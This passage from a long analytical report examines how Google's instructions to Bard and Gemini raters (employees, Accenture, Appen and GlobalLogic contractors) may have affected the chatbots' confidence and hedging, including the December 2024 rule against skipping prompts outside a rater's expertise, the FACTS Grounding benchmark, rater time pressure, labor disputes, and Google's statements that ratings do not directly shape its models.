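The rule to keep an unopinionated tone encourages hedging on matters of opinion. If a user asks whether renting is better than buying, an employee who follows the rule will set out some considerations and decline to choose. But the rule has little effect on factual claims. "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure" is as neutral as "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure in some people", and it sounds surer. A neutral tone may even make an answer sound more authoritative, because encyclopedias use it. The rule about emotions shouldn't affect hedging much, unless some employees took "I'm not sure" to express a feeling.

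Google kept the idea of neutrality for Gemini. In July 2024 it released a public code of behavior, *Our approach to the Gemini app*, which calls for answers that convey no particular opinion unless the user asks for one. If someone asks whether North Dakota or South Dakota is better, Gemini should point out that people disagree and offer a range of relevant information. If someone asks whom to vote for in the next American presidential election, it should refer the user to Google Search instead of answering, according to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024).

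Under the code, Gemini should hold back on contested questions but be definite about established facts. If a user wants arguments that the moon landing was fake, for example, Gemini should explain that the claim isn't factual, and may then describe some popular arguments for it. Google also wanted Gemini to be "genuine, curious, warm, and vibrant", which goes beyond what it had asked of employees in 2023. It still lists among Gemini's known limitations responses that falsely suggest Gemini has personal opinions or feelings.

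The resemblance between the memo and the later code shows that Google's aims were fairly stable. The employees' rewrites may still have had no lasting effect, because Google could have taught each new model the same behavior with fresh examples.

### A thumbs down for medical advice

If Bard offered legal, medical or financial advice, employees were to give the answer a thumbs down instead of rewriting it. They were also to give hateful or abusive answers a thumbs down.

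Google had obvious reasons for this, since most of its employees are not doctors or lawyers, and a well-meant correction about a drug dose could do harm. But employees were apparently told to reject such answers because of the subject, whether or not the advice was sound. If Google used these votes in training, they would have discouraged Bard from giving medical advice, or at least anything that looked like it.

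A thumbs down also gives a model much less information than a rewrite. An employee who corrected an answer about the tides gave Bard an example of a good answer, while one who rejected an answer about ibuprofen didn't show it how to give a better one, such as by explaining which tablets were a problem and how strong the evidence was. A model trained only on such rejections could learn to avoid the subject or add a general disclaimer, but it would have much more trouble learning which claims to qualify.

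For the contract raters, by contrast, medicine was an ordinary subject, and at least some of their guidelines rewarded helpful, specific answers. Google may have changed its policy between February and July, or it may have wanted employees to avoid subjects it planned to handle differently. But if the same model was trained on both groups' work, that training would have encouraged it to give specific medical information without sounding as if it was giving medical advice. An answer that states a dose firmly and ends with "This is not medical advice" would partly satisfy both aims.

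That is a guess about how the two sets of instructions might combine. The published reports don't show how many medical answers employees rejected or what Google did with the votes.

### The writers at Accenture

Accenture's workers instead wrote "creative responses" for Bard, Alba reported. They might write a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare one day and debug computer code another. Their task was to file as many of these responses as possible each working day.

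They briefly had to review obscene, graphic and offensive prompts instead. After one worker complained to Accenture's human resources department, the project ended abruptly for the team in the United States, though some of their counterparts in Manila kept working on Bard. Accenture told Alba that it does not comment on its work for clients.

Most of this writing has no obvious connection to confidence or hedging. A poem about dragons makes no claims that a reader might rely on, and a programmer can usually test code by running it. The pressure to write a lot might have affected the poems' quality, but it wouldn't have made them overconfident.

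If such examples made up a large share of Bard's training, they could have indirectly made it less likely to hedge. Someone whose job is to produce as many answers as possible has little reason to write "I don't know" or "that depends", so a model trained on those answers would have few examples of either to imitate. Google didn't publish how many responses Accenture's workers wrote, and it could have balanced them with other kinds of examples, as it later did by adding hedged examples to Gemma's training.

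### Confidence, hedging or neither

Three of the contract raters' instructions were the most likely to encourage unjustified confidence: to give credit for specificity, to do a quick web search and to be lenient about minor errors. The instruction on freshness may have added a little, because it discouraged admitting that information was old. The task of checking answers against evidence discouraged unjustified confidence, and it could have outweighed all of these if Google collected enough of those ratings and gave them enough weight in training.

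The memo to employees contains most of the instructions that would encourage hedging. Its rule about keeping an unopinionated tone would lead a chatbot to withhold its views, and its rule about giving professional advice a thumbs down would lead the chatbot to refuse or add disclaimers. Only the evidence task gave anyone a reason to keep hedges about particular claims. The rules on coherence, politeness, first-person writing, stereotypes and offensive content have little to do with confidence or hedging, and the same is true of most of what Accenture's workers wrote.

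These instructions may have had very unequal effects. An Appen rater who worked 29 hours a week spent as much time in one week as Pichai had asked of seven to fourteen employees in total, and the raters continued for months. Google has since replaced LaMDA with newer models, so the employees' answers could have influenced Gemini directly only if Google saved and reused them.

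## The December 2024 rule against skipping prompts outside a rater's expertise

In December 2024, the month it previewed Gemini 2.0, Google stopped letting some of the people who rated Gemini's answers skip prompts on subjects they knew nothing about. These raters worked for GlobalLogic, a supplier owned by Hitachi. TechCrunch, which had seen the internal guidance, first reported the change.

Before this rule, raters were told to "please skip this task" if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a prompt, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new instruction was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers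 rate Gemini output* (2024) gives the same wording.

According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, raters could still skip a task in two cases: when essential information was missing, such as the full prompt or answer, and when the task contained harmful content that required special consent forms to evaluate.

Under the rule, someone with no scientific training had to rate the answer to a niche cardiology question that they could once have skipped. Raters sometimes got highly technical answers about rare diseases. One rater objected in an internal message that they had thought skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

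### What skipping is for

Experiments on paid online work support this rater's view. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) tested a payment scheme that encourages workers to skip questions they are unsure of. Some of the questions were tests with known answers. Each right answer to one of these multiplied the worker's pay by 1/T, where T is the confidence the employer wants, such as 3/4. A wrong answer cut the pay to the minimum, and a skip left it unchanged.

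If a worker's chance of being right is p, answering multiplies their pay by p/T on average, so they gain by answering only when p is greater than T. With T at 3/4, someone who guesses between two answers multiplies their pay by about 0.67 on average and would do better to skip. Someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies it by 1.2. In trials on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, data quality often at least doubled, at the same cost or less.

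Those questions, such as whether a photograph showed the Golden Gate Bridge, had definite answers, while comparing two chatbot answers is usually less clear-cut. But Google already tested its search raters with tasks whose answers it had settled, so it could probably have rewarded Gemini's raters for knowing when to skip.

The benefit of skipping also depends on who rates the prompt instead. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add a number β to the usual formula for comparisons, to represent how reliable a particular rater is on a particular subject:

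P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

If β is 0, the rater chooses at random, however much better one answer is. As β rises, the rater picks the better answer more often. Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained a simulated walking figure on the choices of four simulated raters with different specialties. The figure's average score was 259 when a rater was chosen at random for each comparison, and 890 when each comparison went to the rater who knew most about it.

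Employers don't know a real rater's β in advance. A skip gives them a cheap clue, since the rater is reporting their own ignorance.

Some companies have raters skip tasks outside their expertise and give those tasks to specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons, starting in 2024. Raters in the general pool had to skip any task that required coding, even if only one of the two answers contained much code. People with software engineering experience rated the coding tasks, and people with relevant degrees rated the scientific ones. Three to five raters judged each pair and could use a search engine to check facts.

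NVIDIA's raters also had to skip every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, however much they knew about the subject. That kept both bad and good ratings of such advice out of the data. Google may have been trying to avoid a similar gap. If nobody else was rating the prompts that GlobalLogic's raters skipped, a layperson's rating may have seemed better than none.

### Google's reply on accuracy

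Google told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood. For example, a rater who knew nothing about a subject could still point out a formatting problem. Google also mentioned a new benchmark, FACTS Grounding, as a check on Gemini's answers.

The point about formatting is fair, since anyone can see that a table has lost a column or that an answer has ignored half the question. But according to Techzine, GlobalLogic's raters also assessed truthfulness, and Google didn't explain whether they could leave that part blank.

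Even a rater who follows the rule could make Gemini less accurate. Suppose someone who knows no medicine compares two answers about ibuprofen, a dense paragraph that hedges correctly and a neat list of unhedged claims, some of them wrong. The rater judges only the layout and picks the list. This does no harm if the form has a separate box for layout, but if it asks only which answer is better, the reward model might learn to reward lists, unhedged claims or both.

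### What FACTS Grounding can check

Google released FACTS Grounding on 17 December 2024, about a week after the rule changed. It has 1,719 test cases, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). In each one, a model receives a document of up to about 20,000 words and a request, such as to summarize a study of pregnancy after 40, and must answer from the document alone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the answers. They reject answers that don't properly address the request, then fail any others that contain even one claim the document doesn't support.

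This can catch answers that sound more certain than their source document, as could the task in which Bard's raters compared sentences with their sources.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions tested for its judges. In the version chosen for the Gemini and GPT-4o judges, general disclaimers, like greetings, need no support from the document. Adding "consult a doctor" therefore doesn't change the result for an unhedged wrong answer or for a good one.

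The judges also miss many unsupported answers. Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with people's on about 400 answers. Even with the best instructions they found for each judge, GPT-4o passed 32% of the answers that people had marked as unsupported, Claude passed 45% and Gemini passed 56%. Using three judges reduces the effect of each one's bias towards its own answers, but doesn't help much with mistakes that all three tend to overlook.

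Even with better judges, the benchmark wouldn't be a good answer to the raters' complaint, because it leaves out the kind of prompt that worried them. Medical documents make up 29% of the test cases and legal documents 22%, but Google removed requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. A patient layperson could check most of the remaining work by reading the document. The benchmark doesn't test what Gemini will say about ibuprofen when a user asks without attaching a document.

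A benchmark score also describes a whole model. Google might learn from it that a new version makes more unsupported claims, but couldn't use it to correct a bad rating or find which ratings caused the problem.

A year later Google filled part of this gap with *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which added tests of what a model knows from memory and what it can find with a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of the memory questions correctly, up from 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three people had independently checked the reference answer to each of these questions on the web, so Google could arrange careful human fact-checking when it needed reliable answers.

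But the memory questions are about single facts, such as a chemical's boiling point, and the checkers had to mark an answer inaccurate if reliable sources disagreed about it. This is a fair test of knowledge, but not of whether Gemini hedges properly when experts disagree.

### How the rule could reverse a reward

An example with invented numbers shows the rule's possible effect. Raters compare a correct, cautious answer about ibuprofen with a wrong, confident one, and qualified raters pick the correct answer 90% of the time. Under the old rule, everyone else skips the prompt, so the correct answer wins 90% of its comparisons and the formula gives it a reward about 2.2 higher than the wrong answer's.

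Under the new rule, suppose 80% of the raters who judge this pair are unqualified. If they guess, the correct answer's share of the wins is:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The correct answer still wins, but its lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.3.

Now suppose the unqualified raters favor the confident answer 70% of the time:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The wrong answer now wins 58% of the comparisons and its reward is about 0.3 higher, so training would push the chatbot towards it.

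The reversal also happens with other figures. If 80% of raters are unqualified, it happens once they choose the confident answer more than 60% of the time. If they choose it 70% of the time, it happens once more than two-thirds of raters are unqualified. But it depends on unqualified raters favouring confident answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "confidence bias" among the common errors in comparison data and gives expert labels as one remedy, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

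Even plain guessing could do some damage. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small models at Google Research on comparisons, deliberately making a growing share of them wrong. They measured each trained model's win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the model it started from. When fewer than 30% of the comparisons were wrong, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of the comparisons were wrong, but did harm at 50%.

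In the invented example, 42% of the comparisons are wrong if unqualified raters guess, in the range where each further error does serious harm. If they lean towards the confident answer, 58% are wrong, a higher error rate than any Gao and colleagues tried. But the errors in that experiment affected every kind of prompt, while Google's rule affected only prompts that needed expertise. If those were a small part of the data, Gemini's answers on other subjects might hardly change.

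The example also assumes that skipped prompts used to reach qualified raters, that Google doesn't use the raters' notes to filter ratings, and that the ratings train a reward model. Google hasn't publicly confirmed any of this. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, companies keep this work so private that outsiders can't check whether a model's behavior matches the instructions its raters received.

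The rater who objected clearly believed that skipped prompts went to "someone better", but may not have known whether they did. If Google dropped them instead, the old rule produced no comparisons of the two ibuprofen answers. In that case, the new rule would be a slight improvement if unqualified raters guess, since a lead of 0.3 for the correct answer is better than nothing. It would still do harm if they tend to prefer the confident answer.

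If every unqualified rater wrote a note and Google dropped their ratings, the correct answer would again get 90% of the votes, though from only a fifth as many ratings. If only half of them wrote one, 20 qualified and 40 unqualified raters would remain from every hundred. If 70% of the unqualified raters still preferred the wrong answer, the correct answer would get 18 votes from qualified raters and 12 from unqualified ones, and the 60 votes would be tied.

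Survey research gives good reasons to use such notes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review decades of surveys in which people with no opinion gave one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results changed dramatically when the surveys offered "I don't know" as an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving responses that don't reflect a real opinion out of a chatbot's training, or giving them less weight. They focus mainly on questions of value, but a rater without medical knowledge who has to judge an answer about a rare disease is in much the same position.

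A rater's note might also reveal guesses that software can't detect. Gao and colleagues tried dropping the comparisons in which neither answer was clearly better. This helped with some kinds of error but not with purely random ones, because you can't tell from a pair of answers that the rater chose between them at random.

Google said in its statement on the new rule that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". If it used these ratings only for evaluation, they wouldn't change any rewards in training. But if the confident answer came from a new version of Gemini and the cautious one from the old version, the new version would win 58% of the time, and Google might release it for that reason.

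### Thirty minutes to compare Gemini with Claude

TechCrunch also reported in December 2024 that contractors were comparing Gemini's answers with those of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*, they had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better, on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness.

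Some answers contained text identifying them as Claude's, according to Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude*, so raters sometimes knew which company's model they were judging. Claude was also more cautious than Gemini and sometimes refused prompts as unsafe. A rater's preference for caution or directness could therefore have affected which model was rated higher.

Google DeepMind confirmed that it compares its models' answers with those of rival models, but said it doesn't train Gemini on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without its approval. Anthropic, which counts Google as an investor, declined to comment on whether Google had permission for the tests.

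Thirty minutes is ten times the shortest deadline in the documents Bloomberg obtained in 2023, and three times what Stackhouse thought a typical task needed. In that time, someone with no medical training could find a reliable page about ibuprofen and check most of an answer against it.

Good tools can also make up for some missing expertise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that on questions with fairly clear answers, people working without AI tools agreed with carefully verified choices 81% of the time, while an AI model guided by human judgments and similar examples agreed 93% of the time.

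None of these outlets reported whether the ban on skipping applied to the Claude comparisons, or whether GlobalLogic's raters had as much time for their other tasks as they had for those comparisons. If they had that much time, many of the unqualified raters in the ibuprofen example could have looked up the facts instead of guessing.

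## GlobalLogic's Gemini raters in 2025

In 2025, some of GlobalLogic's raters had only about five minutes for tasks other than the Claude comparisons. Many were better educated than their work required. GlobalLogic divided them into generalist raters and "super raters", who earned more and usually had a master's degree or a doctorate.

Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, started on 1 May 2023 as one of the first 25 super raters on Google's AI products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and using staffing agencies to find more. It had about 1,800 raters of both kinds in January 2025, but laid off hundreds over the next few months and had about 1,400 by late May. An organizer at the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google might rely on as many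 as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten suppliers.

In April 2025, raters released the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, which included their own pay figures. Generalists without a promotion earned an average of $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85, though some super raters hired in 2023 had started at $28 to $32. According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'*, WIRED reported in September 2025 that super raters earned $28 to $32 if GlobalLogic hired them directly but $18 to $22 through subcontractors. The two sets of figures are consistent if most super raters in 2025 worked for subcontractors or had joined after the best-paid group.

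### Rewriting answers

Levario often graded and rewrote AI answers, or drafted detailed instructions that Google used to train its products. Super raters also edited AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, according to Outlook Business's *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

Rewriting an answer can affect a chatbot's style more directly than choosing between two, because engineers can use the new wording as an example for supervised fine-tuning. If an editor cuts "may" from "ibuprofen may weaken some tablets" because the sentence reads better without it, the chatbot could learn to leave it out too. Engineers can also pair the rewrite with the original as a comparison, with the rewrite marked as the preferred answer.

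Nobody has publicly traced one of these rewrites into Gemini's training, but GlobalLogic does sell such work for training models. In *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions*, the company offers customers "RLHF and Supervised Fine-tuning" and promises that its raters "directly enhance model capabilities". *Improving AI Accuracy & Trust in Search Through Human-in-the-Loop Intelligence* describes correcting citations, formatting and structure for "a global leader in search", which allowed "continuous refinement of the model". Neither document names Google, though Google is the obvious candidate for the search customer.

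Other raters worked on harmful content. Rachael Sawyer, a generalist, helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. She refused to sign a waiver acknowledging that the work could damage her mental health, and GlobalLogic apparently did not press her. This kind of rating probably affects what Gemini refuses to discuss more than how sure it sounds.

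Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the same target applied to rating AI answers, and that raters had almost no training and relied on documents that didn't cover many of the answers they saw. At five minutes a task, a rater would finish 96 tasks in an eight-hour day, so the target would allow about three mistakes a day.

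GlobalLogic hasn't published its definition of a mistake. It is very unlikely to have counted disagreeing with another rater about which of two answers was better, because OpenAI's contractors agreed on that only 73% of the time. Perhaps the target applied to tasks with settled answers, or to clear breaches of the guidelines. Either way, a rater allowed only three mistakes has a strong reason to give the verdict that a reviewer expects. Search raters had a similar reason on Google's test tasks.

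### Five minutes to check a fact

One worker checked facts all day for Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, and had five minutes for each task. "I feel like a factory worker for knowledge," she told AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man running Google rating projects told them to get their times down or lose their jobs, because they hadn't won the project yet. Competition for Google's business therefore seems to have caused at least some of the hurry. A third worker called the time target "the almighty driver", especially after the layoffs, since nobody knew how their speed compared with others'.

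Andrew Lauzon, who became a super rater in March 2024, said in an interview with the media group More Perfect Union that if raters didn't know something, GlobalLogic told them to "just ask Gemini" and be done in five minutes instead of spending an hour on their own research.

That could help if Gemini led the rater to a reliable page and the rater read it. But a model is a poor check on its own mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 Gemini answers are wrong, and Gemini repeats 15 of those errors when raters ask again. Even raters who notice every contradiction will catch only five. They may also be more confident in the other 15 than if they had guessed. If they then approve those answers, training could reinforce Gemini's tendency to sound certain when it is wrong.

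One rater told the Guardian that she was under pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. She imagined someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and "googling what I'm editing".

If she was editing the text, as her words suggest, she had more influence on it than a rater who only picks the better answer. "Googling" also suggests she may have been working on AI Overviews, not the Gemini chatbot. Her account is good evidence that a hurried worker handled advice a patient might rely on. But it doesn't show that the advice was wrong, and Tangermann doesn't report how long she had or whether she could consult a medical source.

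Another rater, who worked for the subcontractor Cynet, said the model had made a "completely false" claim that ginkgo, a herbal supplement, could control tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that some psychiatric drugs cause. The model's claim was probably overstated rather than false. In 2013 the American Academy of Neurology advised, on limited evidence, that ginkgo extract probably does help. A good answer would have kept the "probably" and told the patient to ask a doctor before trying it. A rater with five minutes could easily mark the claim false, which may teach the model to avoid the subject, or true, which may teach it to overstate the evidence.

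### Better educated, but not matched to the work

Super raters did the same kind of work as generalists, according to Fraizer, though a workforce with so many advanced degrees should have been able to avoid some of these problems. A worker with a PhD, whose supplier AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't name, said recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that the experts' work had only ever differed on one task.

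A doctorate in biology is little help with a question about tenancy law. Imagine that every rater is an expert in one of 20 subjects, that specialist prompts are spread evenly across the subjects, and that the supplier hands them out at random. Only 5% would reach the right expert. If experts pick the better answer 90% of the time and everyone else guesses, the better answer wins:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52

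It would win 90% of the time if each prompt went to the right expert. Educated people may well be better than average at looking things up, so 52% is too low for tasks with enough time. GlobalLogic's raters had less chance to use that advantage because they had little time and a December 2024 rule barred them from skipping prompts outside their expertise.

Appen's raters earned $14 to $14.50 an hour in 2023 and described time limits of two or three minutes. GlobalLogic's raters earned more and some had five minutes, but the extra time wasn't necessarily an improvement, because checking or rewriting a paragraph can take much longer than choosing between two. Some also had less chance to learn from experience. One worker had become skilled at judging a model's accuracy, tone and relevance when her tasks changed without warning, and after that she did completely different work each day.

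Like the Appen raters, GlobalLogic's raters often didn't know what their work was for. One told the Guardian, "We had no idea where it was going." A rater who knew her rewrite would become a training example might take more care with hedges like "may" than one who thought she was filling in a quality survey.

More people spoke publicly in 2025 than in 2023, but fewer than the number of articles suggests, because the same people appear in several reports. Levario appears in those by Bloomberg, The Nation and WIRED, Sawyer in those by The Nation and the Guardian, and Lauzon in WIRED and More Perfect Union's video. Levario and Lauzon belonged to the union, which also helped run the survey that produced the accounts of five-minute tasks. These ties are a reason for caution about how common the worst conditions were. But the internal guidance that TechCrunch saw also supports the complaint about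 subject knowledge.

### Limits on talk

On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and working conditions. About two weeks later the company restricted the channels. Fraizer reported that the company banned raters from using them during working hours. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports the union's narrower allegation that raters could no longer discuss wages on the channels but could still discuss other subjects unrelated to work.

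In a recording that supports the union's version, a manager encourages raters to share memes and jokes but calls money and days off "more of a one-on-one thing". American law protects employees' right to discuss working conditions, whether or not they have a union.

GlobalLogic fired Levario that February, days after he had sent a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi. He said the company told him he had broken the new policy. It later fired Michael Bailey, a super rater who had recorded his own disciplinary meeting and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. It also fired a worker who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

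The union filed its first charge with the National Labor Relations Board on 18 February, alleging coercive rules and retaliation (NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025)). Its second, on 7 March, also named Digitive and alleged surveillance or similar coercion (NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025)). A third charge, filed on 30 May, alleged an unlawful discharge, according to the NLRB. The timing of Levario's firing and the manager's words make retaliation plausible, but the board doesn't appear to have ruled on any of the three charges. It lacked enough members to issue rulings for much of 2025.

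Some restrictions could have affected the ratings. Fraizer reported that GlobalLogic forbade content moderators to ask each other too many questions, even though it expected 97% accuracy. Keeping raters apart wastes much of the benefit of hiring educated people, because a rater who knows nothing about a drug may do best to ask a colleague with a doctorate in pharmacology. A company can still have a good reason to do it, since raters might otherwise copy each other's mistakes.

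### The August layoffs and the automatic rater

WIRED reported that more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025. Some worked for GlobalLogic and others for its staffing firms. Lauzon learned by email that he was one of them. When he asked why, he was told of a "ramp-down on the project".

Workers alleged that the layoffs were part of an effort to silence protests, and that GlobalLogic was replacing experienced raters with lower-paid ones. GlobalLogic declined to comment. The layoffs could instead be explained by a shrinking project, but that explanation would be weaker if the company was hiring for the same work at the time. Workers said it regularly cut staff while hiring others, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the new hires did the same jobs.

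Some raters believed they were also training a machine to replace them. According to HR Grapevine, internal documents reviewed by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was developing AI that could automate rating. Outlook Business instead describes the system as Google's. This matters because GlobalLogic might use such a tool only to check its own staff, while Google could use one to score Gemini's answers. A Digitive worker on Google projects said more directly, "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks."

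A company would need that sort of work to train an automatic rater, though it could also use it to test one. Google had been building automatic raters since the first Gemini, so the allegation is believable. It is less certain whether Google or GlobalLogic meant this one to replace people.

An automatic rater could have advantages over a hurried person, such as time to look up every claim. But if it learns from hurried people's choices, it may exaggerate their preferences. Suppose 58% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious correct one, as in the earlier example of the skipping rule. An automatic rater that learned this pattern and had to name a winner would choose the confident answer every time it recognized such a pair, because most raters prefer it. If it gave a probability instead, it would report 58%, which wouldn't exaggerate the preference.

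### Google's reply, and 2026

Google told Bloomberg in February 2025, "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," and said that it audits suppliers' compliance with its code of conduct. In September it said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their employees' working conditions. Google had said much the same about Appen.

As a reply about firings and wages, this has some force, since GlobalLogic made those decisions. It is less of an answer to the complaints about accuracy. Whoever employs a rater, Google receives the rating and can decide whether five minutes is enough. (In its separate statement that ratings do not directly affect its models, Google addressed their use, not their quality.)

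In April 2025 a court nullified an earlier ruling that Google was the joint employer of another group of contractors, Fraizer reported. On 8 April 2026, the labor board ordered Google to bargain with the writers of its help pages, who work for Accenture. Google objected that it had stopped maintaining standards for their wages and benefits in July 2024, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. The board said Google had raised this too late, so the board didn't decide whether the change would have made a difference.

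The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) called the ruling a victory for contractors throughout the industry and said Google still had full control over the work. Google said it would appeal, and the case went to a federal appeals court in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026).

Even if Google loses, the ruling won't automatically cover GlobalLogic's raters. In 2023 the union named both Google and Appen in its charge over the six fired raters. But the titles of its three GlobalLogic cases list only GlobalLogic, Hitachi and Digitive as employers, so those cases may end without anyone deciding how much control Google had over the raters' work.

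## Google's statement that ratings do not directly shape its models

Google replied that its suppliers employed the raters. It has also told reporters at least three times, in slightly different words, that ratings don't directly affect its AI. If so, hurried or unqualified raters would do Gemini less harm than the raters feared.

| When and to whom | What ratings do not "directly impact" | What Google said ratings do |
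|---|---|---|
| July 2023, to Alba | "the output of our models" | give "more precise feedback to improve these models" |
| December 2024, to Engadget | "our algorithms" | "help us measure how well our systems are working" |
| 2025, to the Guardian, as Tangermann quotes it | "our algorithms or models" | "help us measure how well our systems are working" |

### Output, algorithms and models

A chatbot's output is the text it writes for a user. Training produces its model, the huge set of numbers that determines this text. An algorithm is a procedure, such as the one engineers use to turn comparisons into rewards.

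Suppose Google trains a reward model on ratings and then uses it to train Gemini. The 2023 wording would be defensible, because the ratings would affect what Gemini writes only through the reward model. The 2024 wording would also be defensible if "algorithms" means only procedures, since the ratings would change the data but not the procedures. The 2025 wording would be false, because the reward model is itself a model and learns directly from ratings.

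Whoever wrote these statements probably didn't have such fine distinctions in mind, and by "models" Google may have meant only the ones it releases. Loose wording is a less likely explanation for the change in what Google said ratings are for. In 2023 it said that ratings helped improve its models and that it wasn't relying only on raters for this, which implies that it was relying on them to some extent. By December 2024 it described ratings as a way to measure its systems and no longer mentioned improving them.

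Google also told Engadget that raters give feedback on "the style, format, and other factors" as well as on content. Google presumably meant this to reassure people who worried about laypeople checking medical facts, but it also confirms that Google asks raters to judge style. If their ratings influence Gemini at all, its style is an obvious place to look for that influence.

### A claim that began in Search

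Google said much the same about its search raters long before Bard. According to Search Engine Land, Google has always said their feedback doesn't directly affect rankings, though it may use the feedback to evaluate changes.

Google's statement is informative about Search, where website owners want to know whether a low rating will lower their ranking. If an engineer proposed ranking hospitals' websites higher for medical questions, Google could run the old and new versions on the same few thousand searches, have raters score both sets of results, and adopt the change if the new results scored better. A low rating for a bakery's website in such a test wouldn't directly move the bakery down the page. The ratings help engineers decide whether to adopt a change that the engineers designed themselves.

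Engineers don't write rules for most of a chatbot's habits, such as whether Gemini includes "may" in a sentence about ibuprofen. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and people's preferences can be part of the score. An engineer can read a proposed change to a ranking formula and reject it, but can't identify everything a chatbot has learned from a hundred thousand comparisons.

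The distinction between testing a system and building it therefore holds for a chatbot only if Google keeps the ratings for each purpose separate. It would also fail for Search if Google trained a ranking system on ratings. In 2025 Google still called the people who rated its AI "quality raters", as it does in Search. Many of Bard's raters had come from Search, and Google may have carried the statement over from there too.

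### If Google uses ratings only for evaluation

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the statement most naturally mean that Google uses ratings only as measurements and never as training data. Google certainly uses some ratings this way. But measurements can also shape a model if developers keep the model versions that score well. In *Gemini*, Google describes collecting people's judgments of answers about images for "model comparison and selection".

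Selection can greatly change a group without changing any individual in it. For example, a farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs will have a different flock after some years.

Engineers can change a chatbot's style by using ratings to choose between versions, even if no version trains on the ratings. Suppose they train eight versions that happen to differ in how flatly they state things. Raters like flat statements, and the correlation between a version's flatness and its average rating is 0.5. The best-rated version will be about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above average in its rating, so on average it will be about 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 standard deviations above average in flatness. If the engineers build eight new versions from the winner, with the same spread, and continue for five rounds in total, the chatbot will end up about 3.5 standard deviations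 flatter than the first round's average. Fewer than one in a thousand versions like those in the first round would be that flat.

Real selection is probably weaker than this. Google also tests for accuracy and safety, which would count against a version that was flat and wrong. Choosing one version out of eight conveys far less about raters' tastes than training on thousands of comparisons. Engineers can also choose only among the versions they have made. If Google used these ratings only for evaluation, that would be a reason to worry less about them, but not to ignore them.

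Test results can also influence the next model through the people who read them. Google's first Gemini report distinguishes "development evaluations", which are used to improve the models, from "assurance evaluations", which a separate group runs for governance and review. Google keeps the assurance test questions from the developers but still feeds "high-level insights" back into training. One such insight would be that raters find the new version too hesitant about medicines. An engineer who heard this could write new training examples with fewer hedges, without any ratings entering the training data.

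The same report shows how ratings can support decisions about training. Google compared a version of Gemini trained on images and text with an equivalent one trained on text alone. Raters scored the two almost the same on text-only tasks, with a difference of 0.01 on a scale from -1.5 to 1.5. In another comparison, a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback beat one with only supervised fine-tuning by 0.22 on questions about images. Results like these give engineers a reason to add the image data and keep the reinforcement learning, and both change the model a great deal.

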